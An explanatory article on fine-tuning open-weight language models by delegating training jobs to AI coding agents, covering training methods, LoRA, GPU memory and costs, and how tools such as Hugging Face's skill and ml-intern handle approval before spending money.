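# Fine-tuning open-weight language models through AI coding agents

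## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and coding agents

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, on new data or new rewards, to change how it behaves. A clinic might fine-tune a general language model to write letters in its own format. A games studio might want one that talks like a particular character. This used to require someone who could write training code and manage rented hardware. Since late 2025, people have been able to hand much of the work to coding agents, which are programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in which a language model runs commands on a computer and acts on the results. Delegated training is fine-tuning in which the agent prepares, submits and monitors the training jobs for the user.

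### Weights and openness

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Model names often include a rough parameter count. For example, Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about eight billion.

Training an open-weight model from scratch is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reported that a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, took about 56 days to train on 1,024 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training). At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $2.75 million. Teaching the model to predict text took about 47 of those days, which anyone who starts from the finished weights can skip. Turning it into a useful assistant took only nine.

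An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify, within the terms of its licence. Many people get these models from the Hub, Hugging Face's public site for models and datasets. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own machines, and customers send text in and receive text back. Customers can fine-tune these models only if the company sells that as a service, and the company can withdraw the model.

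Open weights alone also don't make a model open source, though people often confuse the two terms. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and the means to do so: the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many open-weight releases lack the code and the data information.

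In May 2026, G7 digital ministers agreed on terms for different degrees of openness (G7, 2026). The most open category, "Open Source AI with Open Data", includes the full training data. "Open Source AI" may leave out data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The Open Source Initiative (2026) pointed out that this exception is narrower than the one in the older definition. "Open Weights AI" provides the weights and the code to run them under an open-source licence, while "Weights Available AI" has a licence that restricts, for example, commercial use. People commonly use "open-weight" for both of these last two categories, so anyone planning to train a model and sell the result needs to read the licence.

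### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model that its developer has trained only to predict text, so it continues a prompt rather than answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a very large base model. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

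Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and it is made up of fine-tuning runs. The official instruct model is the one the developer post-trains and releases. The names can be misleading. *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, compares Alibaba's base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with the post-trained version, which is called Qwen3-8B. Some developers don't release a base model for every size, and Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has none. A user who fine-tunes a base model has to teach it everything about being an assistant. Fine-tuning an instruct model saves that effort but can weaken some of what the developer trained into it.

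Lambert thinks the base model sets most of a language model's potential and post-training draws it out. The gains can still be large. The second version of OLMoE Instruct, a small Allen Institute model, averaged 48 on popular tests, up from 35, almost entirely because of new post-training. Lambert expects this view to hold only for lighter recipes, since leading laboratories now use so much computing power for reinforcement learning that they may be building new abilities. Fine-tuning on one rented GPU is a light recipe, so it will probably sharpen or redirect what a model can already do and is unlikely to make a small model broadly smarter.

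### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. If a bicycle shop wants a model that replies to customers, one training example might pair the question "My chain skips when I climb. Why?" with a good mechanic's answer: "Most likely the chain or the cassette is worn. Bring it in and we will measure it for free." For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, the model computes a probability, given the question and the preceding tokens of the answer. The training program then adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. With x as the question and y₁, y₂ and so on as the tokens of the answer, it maximises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all tokens and all examples. Base models also learn by predicting the next token, but from different data.

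Training a model to imitate examples does not directly teach it what to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. For the skipping chain, the better answer might be the mechanic's two sentences, and the worse one a correct but rambling essay on the history of the derailleur. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, and compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version to keep it from changing too much. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trained a separate "reward model" to score answers, then trained the language model to get higher scores.

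*Direct Preference Optimization* (May 2023) reported that its shortcut matched or beat the older algorithms with almost no tuning of settings. But Lambert, who worked on some of the early DPO models, recalls that the method produced nothing clearly influential for months after the paper came out. According to Lambert, the breakthroughs all depended on finding a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights.

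Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't need example solutions, only a way to score the solutions the model generates. For example, the answer to "A train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10. How many minutes does the journey take?" is 155, which a short program can check. If the model generates four solutions and one is right, that one gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25. The right solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, so the update makes the right solution more likely and the wrong ones less likely. (The original method also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards.) If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the difficulty of the problems matters.

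GRPO uses the average in place of the extra model that an earlier algorithm, PPO, trained, which saves a good deal of computing. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and reported that it raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 82.9% to 88.2%.

Developers often chain the methods, but there is no settled order for an agent or a person to look up. Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on their reasoning model and saw gains at each stage, but they also trained a variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The Apertus 1.5 team, which also built a fully open model, put reinforcement learning before DPO.

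### LoRA, checkpoints and quantized copies

Any of these methods can update every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. The usual way to reduce this is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original weights and trained small matrices beside them. LoRA replaces a large matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows (a "rank" of 8), together they hold 65,536. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the user can permanently add BA to W, so the model runs no slower than before. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

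Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning seems to reduce quality only slightly for most projects of this kind. In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, but learned less efficiently when the dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. For supervised training, the company compared how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed tasks, so the results don't fully establish that LoRA performs tasks equally well. The match also depends on the learning rate, which for LoRA worked best at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

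A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, made during or after training. A run can resume from a checkpoint after a crash, and the user can go back to an earlier one if later training made the model worse. (Claude Code also has "checkpoints", but those are snapshots for undoing file edits.) A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly four instead of sixteen. This loses some accuracy but makes many models small enough to run on a laptop. Quantized copies are usually saved as GGUF files, which free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can open.

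### What fine-tuning asked of a person

The first job was preparing the data. According to Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), badly formatted datasets are the most common reason that training fails. DPO software, for instance, may look for columns named exactly "chosen" and "rejected" and stop if they are named "good_response" and "bad_response". Then someone had to pick a GPU with enough memory and choose the settings. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists the decisions that every SFT run requires: learning rate, batch size (how many examples go into each update), LoRA or full fine-tuning, the number of passes through the data, the optimiser and the data itself. When a run crashed, someone had to read the error and work out which decision had caused it. When a run finished, the model still needed testing on examples outside the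 training data, because a model can memorise its training examples and fail on others.

Hugging Face had tried to ease this burden before with AutoTrain, a "no-code" program for 22 kinds of training task (Thakur, 2024). The user fills in a web form or a short configuration file with the model, the dataset, what each column contains, and settings such as the learning rate. AutoTrain then prepares the data and runs the training. Thakur meant it for experienced practitioners as well as people who do not code, and acknowledged that some jobs would need changes it did not support.

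*Fine Tune Models With AutoTrain from HuggingFace*, a tutorial for customers of the cloud company Cloudflare, shows some of the work left to the user. The user had to build a spreadsheet file with a single column called "text", write each example in the format the chosen model expected, and select a GPU from a menu. One setting broke the code that the notebook generated, so the user might have to edit that code to put quotation marks around a word. If memory ran out, the program crashed with a message that did not mention memory, and the tutorial's remedy was to try a bigger GPU.

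Hosted fine-tuning removed more of the labour. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. Customers uploaded a file of examples, OpenAI trained the model on its own hardware, and customers used the result through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI later wrote that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way. These customers never held the weights, and the service is now closing. Under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new customers lost access in May 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new training from 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will work only until OpenAI retires the base model, whereas someone who fine-tuned an open-weight model in 2023 can still run the file.

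### Coding agents and skills

An ordinary chatbot can also write a training script, but the user has to copy it to a machine, run it and paste any errors back into the chat, repeating this until the script works. A coding agent can run the script and read the errors itself. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that a model alone can only respond with text, and that the surrounding program gives it tools to read and edit files, run commands and search the web. The program returns the result of each action to the model, which chooses the next action. This cycle of looking, acting and checking repeats until the task is done or the user interrupts.

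A model that codes well may still lack practical information, such as which GPU suits a given model on a given rental service or how users log in to that service. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that supplies this information. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how an agent uses one. The agent starts a session with only each skill's name and a short description. It loads the main instruction file when a task seems to call for the skill, and opens any further files as it needs them. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025, and Willison (2025) noted within days that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for Codex.

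Hugging Face released its training skill that same month. It contains instructions for the agent on choosing hardware, deciding when to use LoRA, and submitting training jobs, which are scripts that run on rented machines instead of the user's computer. The skill covers SFT, DPO and GRPO.

AutoTrain automated a fixed recipe. The user or a default setting determined each choice before the run started, and a bad choice ended the run. An agent makes many of those choices after looking at the data and the model, and it can revise them. If a job runs out of memory, the agent can read the log and propose a smaller batch or a larger GPU; if the columns have the wrong names, it can write code to map them. Agents are less repeatable, however, because the same request may lead to different runs, while the same configuration file should give nearly the same run twice. Skills restore some repeatability,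 since they can include ready-made scripts that, as Anthropic points out, work the same way every time. Hugging Face combined the two approaches by preparing a training script that the agent edits to fit the job.

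## How an agent takes a training job from request to finished model

In delegated training, the agent prepares, submits and monitors the job. To prepare it, the agent turns the request into a script that specifies the model, dataset, GPU and settings. To submit it, the agent runs the command that starts the rented machine. Monitoring means reading the logs and acting on them. If the user does any of these steps, the delegation is only partial.

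### Four degrees of delegation

Suppose the bicycle shop has 2,000 old emails with good answers and wants a model that drafts replies. The owner can choose how much of the work to give the agent.

In script-writing, the agent writes the training code and the owner runs it. KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern* suggests a beginner's prompt that asks for a short LoRA script and tells the agent not to launch training yet. Strictly speaking, this isn't delegated training, because the agent doesn't submit the job.

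With approved submission, the agent shows the owner its plan and the expected cost, and starts the job only after the owner agrees. An approval step is a point like this, where the agent must stop until a person accepts its plan or its cost. With unapproved submission, the agent starts the job immediately, and the owner may learn the cost only afterwards.

With open-ended delegation, the owner might ask only for a model that answers customers well. The agent chooses the data and the method, trains a model, looks at the results and tries again. The owner hands over the choice of training data as well as the work of running the job. This kind of delegation can include approval steps.

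A notebook is a document that mixes code with explanation and runs one piece at a time. Notebooks are hard to classify because the same code can belong to script-writing or to a delegated run, depending on who starts the job. If an agent writes a notebook and the user runs it, that is script-writing, even if one of the pieces rents a GPU and starts the training. If the agent also runs the notebook, it is part of a delegated run.

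Hugging Face's *ML Intern API* documents the opposite case. A user gave ml-intern, Hugging Face's machine-learning agent, a finished training script and told it to launch exactly one job, wait, and report. Fourteen minutes later, the agent had published a small film-review classifier that correctly labeled 81.5% of 200 test examples. The agent submitted and monitored the job, but the user had already made the training decisions, so this case does not meet the definition. Some of the risks are the same, though, because the agent still needed the user's permission to spend money and publish a model.

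Two other cases are easier to rule out as examples of an agent training a model. *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026) presents a Google tool that fine-tunes a small model without the user writing any training code. Like AutoTrain, it is a fixed tool and involves no agent. In *Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000*, Rogge (2026) gave a coding agent access to rented GPUs for an afternoon and let it experiment. Over 46 valid test runs, the agent raised the speed of an open-weight model from 136 to 190.6 tokens per second by changing how the model ran, without training it.

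### From request to approval

Hugging Face's December 2025 tutorial describes one small training run. The user first installs the training skill and logs in with a write-access token, a password-like code that lets programs save files to their Hugging Face account. The job runs on Hugging Face Jobs, the company's GPU rental service, which requires a paid plan.

The skill's name has changed since the tutorial was published. It is now huggingface-llm-trainer, but the launch page from Hugging Face (2025) lists it as hf-llm-trainer, and Anthropic's *Hugging Face Skills* lists it as hugging-face-model-trainer.

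The user asks Claude to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on the dataset open-r1/codeforces-cots "for instruction following". The dataset contains problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, with solutions.

This one sentence replaces the script or configuration file that the user would once have written, but it omits how many examples to use, how many times to go through them, and what would count as success. It also names the post-trained model. A user who wanted the base model would have to know to ask for the version with "Base" in its name, because an agent that takes the request literally has no reason to mention it.

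The agent then checks the dataset by running a short script on an ordinary processor, which costs about a cent. It reports whether the data is ready for each training method, needs changes, or won't work. If the columns have the wrong names, the script also produces code to fix them. Without the agent, the user would have to open the dataset and compare it with the training software's documentation.

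According to the instructions for Hugging Face's *huggingface-llm-trainer* skill, format problems cause more than half of training failures, and an estimated 90% of DPO datasets need their columns mapped. The instructions give no source for either figure, but a one-cent format check is worth running even if both are much too high.

The check covers only the format of the data, so a dataset full of wrong answers can pass. By default, the training software also keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example, and the written-out reasoning for a hard programming problem can be much longer. Unless the agent raises the limit, the model may train on the opening of the reasoning without the solution. This won't crash the job, so the user may never find out.

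Next the agent picks a GPU. For a model this small, it chooses t4-small, the cheapest option, at about $0.75 an hour. The skill includes a table that matches model sizes to machines, so the user doesn't have to work out how much memory the run needs. The job runs out of memory if the GPU is too small, and the user pays for unused capacity if it is too large.

By June 2026, the skill recommended skipping evaluation during quick demos on small GPUs such as t4-small, which saves about 40% of the memory. Without evaluation, the user can see how well the model predicts its training examples, but not how well it does on examples kept out of training.

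Before submitting the job, Claude shows the user a summary with the model, the dataset, the method (SFT), the GPU, the estimated time (about 20 minutes), the estimated cost (about $0.30) and a name for the finished model. Claude also tells the user that the model will go to the Hub automatically, and asks whether to submit the job. The user can change any of this or ask for a trial run on 100 examples first.

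The summary the user approves at this step gives more detail about the cost than about the training. It leaves out the learning rate, the number of examples, the number of passes through them, and whether the model will be tested afterwards. A beginner will probably approve a thirty-cent job without asking about any of these, which is reasonable at that price, but it would be worth asking before a job that takes several hours.

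### An approval step the skill doesn't require

Under the skill's instructions, when a user asks to train a model, the agent "MUST create the training script AND submit the job immediately". Hugging Face included this line in the original version of November 2025, and it was still there in June 2026. The sample reply in the instructions gives the estimated cost only after the job has started. The tutorial, by contrast, gives the impression that the agent will always ask before it spends money.

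The instructions recommend offering a cost estimate when, for example, a job will take more than an hour or cost more than $5, but an agent can offer one without waiting for an answer.

In the tutorial, the agent submits the job after the user approves it, but the written instructions call for submitting without approval. Whether the agent waits for approval will depend on how the language model interprets the instructions and on the coding agent's permission settings. Codex, for instance, can be set to never ask for approval. Users who want to see the plan first should say so in the request and set the coding agent to ask before it submits jobs.

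### From submission to the Hub

Once the user agrees, the agent sends the script to Hugging Face Jobs, which runs it on a temporary machine. The user doesn't have to set up a server, copy files to it or remember to switch it off. The machine can't read files on the user's computer, so the agent usually sends the whole script with the request. It also sends the write-access token, which the job needs to save the finished model to the user's account, though anyone who stole the token could write to the account too.

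Hugging Face deletes everything on the machine when the job ends, so if the token is missing or lacks write permission, the user loses the model even when training succeeds.

Each job also has a time limit of 30 minutes unless the agent changes it. When time runs out, the job stops and the user loses any progress that the script hasn't saved. Thirty minutes would probably be enough for the 20-minute example, but Hugging Face recommends at least one to two hours for most training. The limit also caps the bill, so a t4-small job with a two-hour limit costs at most about $1.50, even if the agent's estimate was badly wrong.

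While the job runs, the script sends measurements to Trackio, a dashboard for following training runs. The most important one is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text. For SFT, it is the average of −log P over the tokens the model is learning to produce, where P is the probability the model gives the correct token. In the tutorial's sample status report, from a longer job, the loss has fallen from 2.41 to 1.23. This means the model's typical probability for the correct token has risen from about 9% (e^−2.41) to about 29% (e^−1.23).

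A falling training loss is a good sign that the training software is working, but much weaker evidence that the model will be useful, because the loss also falls when a model memorises its examples.

The agent can read the job's logs and explain them, so the user no longer has to read them, but it doesn't watch the job continuously. Under the skill's instructions, it waits until the user asks for an update. If a run goes wrong at midnight, it may continue until morning or until it reaches the time limit.

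If the job has failed, the agent can look for the cause and try again. When a job runs out of memory, the skill gives three fixes to try in order:

1. Process one example at a time and combine the results of eight before each update to the weights.
2. Turn on gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing some intermediate results. (It has nothing to do with saved checkpoints of the model.)
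3. Move to a larger GPU.

If a job fails because of a format error, the agent runs the dataset check and applies the fix the check suggests. If the job times out, the agent can raise the time limit to 30% above the estimated time or shorten the training. It can also save a checkpoint to the Hub every 500 steps so that another failure loses less work.

These repairs save the user a lot of searching through error messages, but they can change the training in ways the user doesn't notice. For example, the first memory fix uses eight examples per update, while the same instructions recommend about 128 for the best results. An agent that copies the numbers will stop the crash but may train a worse model. Shortening the training to fit the time limit can also make the model worse. A larger GPU may cost more than the user agreed to, and the skill doesn't require the agent to ask again.

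When training ends, the script uploads the model to the Hub, and the user can load it from there with a few lines of code. The agent can run another job to convert the model to GGUF for use on a laptop. A separate setting controls whether the uploaded model is public.

The process Hugging Face calls "the full loop" doesn't include testing the model, so someone who follows the example will have a new model on the Hub without knowing whether it writes better code than the original Qwen3-0.6B. Hugging Face has a separate skill for evaluation, but the user has to know to ask for it.

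### ml-intern and open-ended delegation

Hugging Face's training skill gives a general coding agent instructions for running a job, whereas its ml-intern, released in April 2026, is a complete agent designed for machine learning. Hugging Face's *ML Intern* lists tools for searching papers, documentation, datasets and code, and for planning, testing code and launching jobs. A user can therefore describe the model they want and leave the agent to look for data and find out how other people have trained similar models.

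*The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself* (Sharma and Abid, 2026) describes a project to make a smaller version of a nine-billion-parameter model that rewrites prompts for an image generator. The original model needs about 20 GB of memory. The project used its answers to 8,797 example requests to train a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs in this way is called distillation. The smaller model was ready the next day and runs without a GPU, and the computing cost was $16. ml-intern asked for a budget before spending anything and ran a small test before the main job. It also evaluated the model before publishing it, which didn't happen in the December example.

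Like other coding agents, ml-intern works in a loop, which it can repeat up to 300 times. The program around the language model checks whether each action needs approval before carrying it out.

Long loops can fail in ways that a single training job can't. The model may keep repeating the same actions, so ml-intern has a "doom loop" detector that looks for repeated patterns and inserts a corrective message. If the model stops before it has finished, ml-intern can insert a message telling it to continue with the next item on its plan, or to investigate if it is stuck. This should help when a model stops too early, but it could also keep an agent working when it would be better to return to the user.

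A comment in Hugging Face's source code describes a more expensive problem. Until 4 May 2026, a conversation too long for the language model could make the program retry repeatedly and fail each time. Each retry cost about $3 with Anthropic's Opus model. The program now ends the session if it can't shorten the conversation. These charges were for the agent's own language model, so a delegated run's total cost includes that model as well as the GPU.

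### When ml-intern asks for approval

In ml-intern, the approval check is part of the program that carries out the model's actions. This is more reliable than an instruction in a skill, because the language model can't skip the check by misreading or ignoring it. By default, the program requires approval before it starts a training job, rents a GPU for testing, uploads or deletes files in certain ways, or creates a repository on the Hub.

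Users can turn most of these checks off, sometimes without meaning to. If someone opens `ml-intern` and then asks it to fine-tune a model, it asks for approval before starting the job. If they include the request in the launch command, as in `ml-intern "fine-tune llama on my dataset"`, it runs in headless mode and approves its own actions. The table compares the main ways of using ml-intern as of mid-2026.

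| How the user runs ml-intern | Before a GPU job | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive session | Waits for approval | The user decides on each job |
| Headless mode | Starts the job | None |
| Web session with automatic approval | Starts the job if the estimated cost fits the remaining budget | The session's budget, if it has one |
| API, for requests from other programs | Starts the job if the estimated cost fits the remaining budget | $5 unless the request sets another amount |

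There is one exception to automatic approval. Scheduled jobs, which can keep recurring, always need a person's approval, even in headless mode.

KDnuggets suggests using headless mode for nightly experiments and describes the setting for the maximum number of iterations as a way to "cap the budget". The setting limits how long the agent can keep working, but it doesn't limit the cost of the jobs the agent starts, because a single iteration can launch a GPU job that runs for hours.

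Mistral, a French AI company, made the opposite choice for its coding agent, Vibe. When Vibe runs unattended, it refuses every action that needs approval unless the user has explicitly turned on automatic approval. This seems the better default for software that can spend money. It would stop some unattended training runs, but the user could prevent that by changing one setting, and would then know that the agent could act without asking.

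A budget is a reasonable compromise for people who don't want to approve every job. With the API, ml-intern pauses when the next action would exceed the budget, and a person can raise the limit or refuse. If several actions are waiting, that person has to accept or reject them all together. The budget relies on estimates, so the final bill may differ. It also limits only spending, so an agent can stay within $5 and still train on poor data.

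Jobs can keep costing money after the user stops the agent. In the May 2026 source code, interrupting ml-intern also cancels the jobs it has started. But according to the API documentation, cancelling a request leaves launched jobs running, so the user has to cancel those separately.

### SageMaker's editable notebooks

In May 2026, Amazon added an agent to SageMaker AI, its cloud service for building and running models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches AI agent experience for model customization* (2026) lists several coding agents that customers can use with it, including Claude Code and Amazon's own Kiro. Like Hugging Face, Amazon supplied the specialist knowledge as skills, but divided the work among nine of them.

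*Agent-guided workflows to accelerate model customization in Amazon SageMaker AI*, an Amazon article reposted by HKU SPACE, describes an agent that begins by asking about the business problem, the people who will use the model and what would count as success. The agent then writes a plan, chooses a base model and recommends SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards that a program can check). Its other skills check the dataset, convert it to the right format, produce the training code and set up an evaluation in which another language model grades the answers.

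This fills two of the gaps in Hugging Face's December example, which did not define success or test the finished model. The user would learn more from a language model's comparison of the finished model with the original than from a falling loss, even though a language model can be a poor judge. The dataset check, like Hugging Face's, covers only the format and structure of the data, so the user still has to find out whether the answers in it are good.

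The agent writes its code as notebooks, which the user can read, edit and rerun. The Decoder's *Amazon brings agentic fine-tuning to SageMaker* says the agent also starts the training. SageMaker can therefore support either script-writing or delegated training, depending on whether the user or the agent runs the notebook. Amazon has since reorganised the skills, and AWS's *Installing Amazon SageMaker AI skills* now covers this work under a single skill, aws-ai-ml, which comes with a larger toolkit for Amazon's cloud services.

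Notebooks also make a run easier to repeat, because a user who keeps the notebook can see which settings the agent chose and run the same code again. Hugging Face's skill tells the agent not to save the training script on the user's computer unless the user asks. Asking is worthwhile for any run more serious than a cheap experiment.

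## Model sizes, training methods and costs

A single GPU can train a model only if its memory can hold both the model and the other data the training software stores there. GPUs with more memory cost more per hour, and a model too large for one GPU has to be split across several, which is harder to set up. An agent can fine-tune a small model for less than a dollar, while a very large one may need many machines.

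### How much memory training takes

To run a model, a GPU has to hold its weights, which usually take two bytes each. Training takes much more. Full fine-tuning with Adam, the most common optimiser (the algorithm that decides how to update the weights), typically needs 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how a change in the weight would affect the loss
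- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that tiny updates don't disappear in rounding

A model with 0.6 billion parameters needs about 10 GB of memory, and one with 7 billion needs about 112 GB. Activations, the intermediate results that the software saves while it processes each example, need additional memory, which grows with the length of the examples and the number processed at once.

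These figures depend on the software. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that only some setups keep the precise copy. Without it, the 7B model needs 84 GB. Hugging Face's *Hardware Selection Guide* uses a more cautious rule of 20 GB per billion parameters, or 140 GB for a 7B model.

LoRA avoids most of the memory needed for gradients and running averages, because the software keeps them only for the small added matrices. For a weight matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, LoRA at rank r trains r(d_in + d_out) parameters. At rank 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 trained parameters, or 0.8% of the matrix's own 16.8 million. If that ratio held throughout a 7B model, LoRA would train about 55 million parameters, which would take less than 1 GB even at 16 bytes each.

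Most of the remaining memory holds the frozen weights, which take about 14 GB for a 7B model. Storing them at four bits each cuts this to 3.5 GB.

Estimates of the total GPU memory needed for LoRA differ enough to affect which GPU the agent should rent. Hamel's *Estimating vRAM* adds the memory for the trainable parameters to the size of the model, then adds 20%. For the 7-billion-parameter model in this example, that comes to about 17 GB. Hugging Face's rule for LoRA is 4 GB per billion parameters, or 28 GB. The A10G, a mid-priced GPU, has 24 GB, so the job would fit by Hamel's estimate but run out of memory by Hugging Face's. Short training examples will probably fit, but long ones may not. A trial run that includes the longest examples would show whether the job fits, for a few cents.

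### Sizes, GPUs and prices

The table combines recommendations from Hugging Face's training skill, hourly prices from its *Pricing and Billing* as of August 2026, and the cost of a complete run from the December 2025 tutorial. The tutorial recommends slightly larger GPUs for some model sizes.

| Parameters | Recommended GPU | Skill's hourly estimate | Listed hourly price | Tutorial's cost per run |
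|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | t4-small | $0.75 | $0.40 | $1–2 |
| 1–3B | t4-medium or l4x1 | $1.50–2.50 | $0.60–0.80 | $5–15 |
| 3–7B | a10g-small or a10g-large | $3.50–5 | $1–1.50 | $15–40 |
| 7–13B, with LoRA | a10g-large or a100-large | $5–10 | $1.50–2.50 | "Not suitable" |
| Over 13B, with LoRA | a100-large or two A10Gs | $10–20 | $2.50–3 | "Not suitable" |

The skill's estimates are roughly two to seven times the listed prices. At $0.40 an hour, the tutorial's 20-minute job would cost about 13 cents, not 30. An agent that relies on the skill will usually overestimate the bill. This is better than underestimating it, but an agent with a spending limit might turn down a job that the user could afford. Users can ask the agent to look up current prices first, which takes one command.

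Hugging Face has also made it easier to get started. In June 2026, the skill still listed a paid subscription as a requirement, but by August anyone with a positive credit balance could run a job.

A more expensive machine doesn't always have more GPU memory. The small and large A10G machines both have 24 GB, and the large one adds only CPUs, RAM and storage. Yet the skill's advice is to move from small to large when a job runs out of memory. If the job ran out of GPU memory, the user would pay 50% more per hour and the job would probably crash again.

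Hugging Face's tutorial also contradicts itself about the largest model an agent can train. It first lists models from 0.5B to 70B parameters as supported. Later it says LoRA makes 7B and 13B models feasible on a single GPU, but then describes jobs of 7B and above as unsuitable. A reader asked in the comments which figure was right.

The skill's instructions support the higher range. The Hugging Face versions from November 2025 and June 2026 both include models over 13B, with LoRA. The later version also recommends the Unsloth training library for these models. Hugging Face says Unsloth uses about 60% less GPU memory than the standard software and is about twice as fast.

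Based on memory requirements, fine-tuning a 70B model also seems possible, within limits. At four bits per weight, the model takes 35 GB, which leaves room for LoRA training on an A100 with 80 GB. At 16 bits it takes 140 GB and needs several GPUs. Full fine-tuning would need about 1,120 GB. The largest machine on Hugging Face's price list has eight H200 GPUs with 1,128 GB in total, so almost nothing would be left for activations.

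A beginner can reasonably ask an agent to train a 13B model with LoRA, but should check which GPU it picks. The weights alone take 26 GB at 16 bits, so they won't fit on the a10g-large that the skill offers for this size unless the agent quantizes them. A 70B run is possible in theory, but the tutorial's worked example uses a model with only 0.6B parameters, so the user should expect more trial and error.

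Smaller models are also cheaper to run after training. Hugging Face (2026) recommends the 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2.5 for projects with coding agents. Fine-tuning it can cost a few dollars, and the finished model needs less than 1 GB of memory, so it can run on a phone.

### From SFT to a laptop

Suppose the bicycle shop wants a 7B model that drafts replies on the owner's laptop. The owner can ask the agent for three jobs, each starting from the previous one's result.

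The first job is SFT with LoRA on the shop's 2,000 emails. Hugging Face suggests a time limit of four to six hours for serious training of a 3–7B model. A job that ran to that limit on an a10g-large would cost $6 to $9.

The second job could be DPO, using pairs of draft replies that the owner has compared. DPO uses a frozen copy of the starting model, which could mean storing another 14 GB of weights. With LoRA, the software can avoid this by merging the first job's matrices into the weights and training new ones, which it can switch off to get the starting model back.

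GRPO would make more sense than DPO for a task with checkable answers, such as working out the total price of a repair from a shop's price list. It takes longer because the model has to write its own answers during training, while DPO only processes answers that already exist. With 1,000 questions and eight 500-token answers to each, the model would generate four million tokens in a single pass.

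In the last job, the agent merges any remaining LoRA matrices into the weights, converts the model to GGUF, quantizes it and uploads it to the Hub. Quantization shrinks a 7B model from about 14 GB to between 2 and 8 GB. Hugging Face's sample conversion job has a 45-minute limit on an a10g-large, so it costs at most $1.13.

If DPO takes as long as SFT, the three jobs cost about $13 to $19 in total. The owner should keep the checkpoint from each job and test them all on the same unseen emails, because DPO can make a good SFT model worse. The GGUF copy needs the same test, since quantization can also change the answers and this is the copy the shop will use.

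### A counting task built by an agent

In a July 2026 walkthrough, the chipmaker NVIDIA asked an agent to create the training task. NVIDIA used Codex with GPT-5.5 on a rented machine with one 48 GB L40S GPU, and supplied three skills. These covered how to use the machine, how to keep a diary so that the agent could resume after a disconnection, and how to run a series of experiments and record the results.

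The agent first installed NVIDIA's reinforcement learning software, downloaded a model and got one small training test to work. This took between 40 minutes and an hour. NVIDIA then asked for a new environment, meaning a program that gives a model tasks and scores its answers. Using an existing environment as a guide, the agent wrote one that draws coloured stars on canvases of different sizes and asks the model to count the stars of each colour.

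NVIDIA gave a coding agent five hours to improve Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that can read images, and told it to measure the starting accuracy first. Accuracy on a counting task rose from 25.0% to 96.9%. Renting the same GPU from Hugging Face for five hours would cost $9, plus the agent's model fees.

NVIDIA presents this as part of a reinforcement learning workflow, but it told the agent to use SFT for the counting task. The result shows that the agent could build a task, train a model on it and measure a large improvement when a person set the goal and time limit, but it isn't evidence that the agent can get large gains from reinforcement learning.

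Counting stars is an unusually favourable task because the program that draws each picture can also label it with the correct count, and can produce as many examples as the agent needs. The bicycle shop has no program that can write good replies to customers.

In the last part of the walkthrough, the agent implemented a reinforcement learning method from a research paper and began a 10-hour training run to test it. This is closer to what researchers do, but starting a run is much weaker evidence than completing one that produces a better model.

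### Training services for larger models

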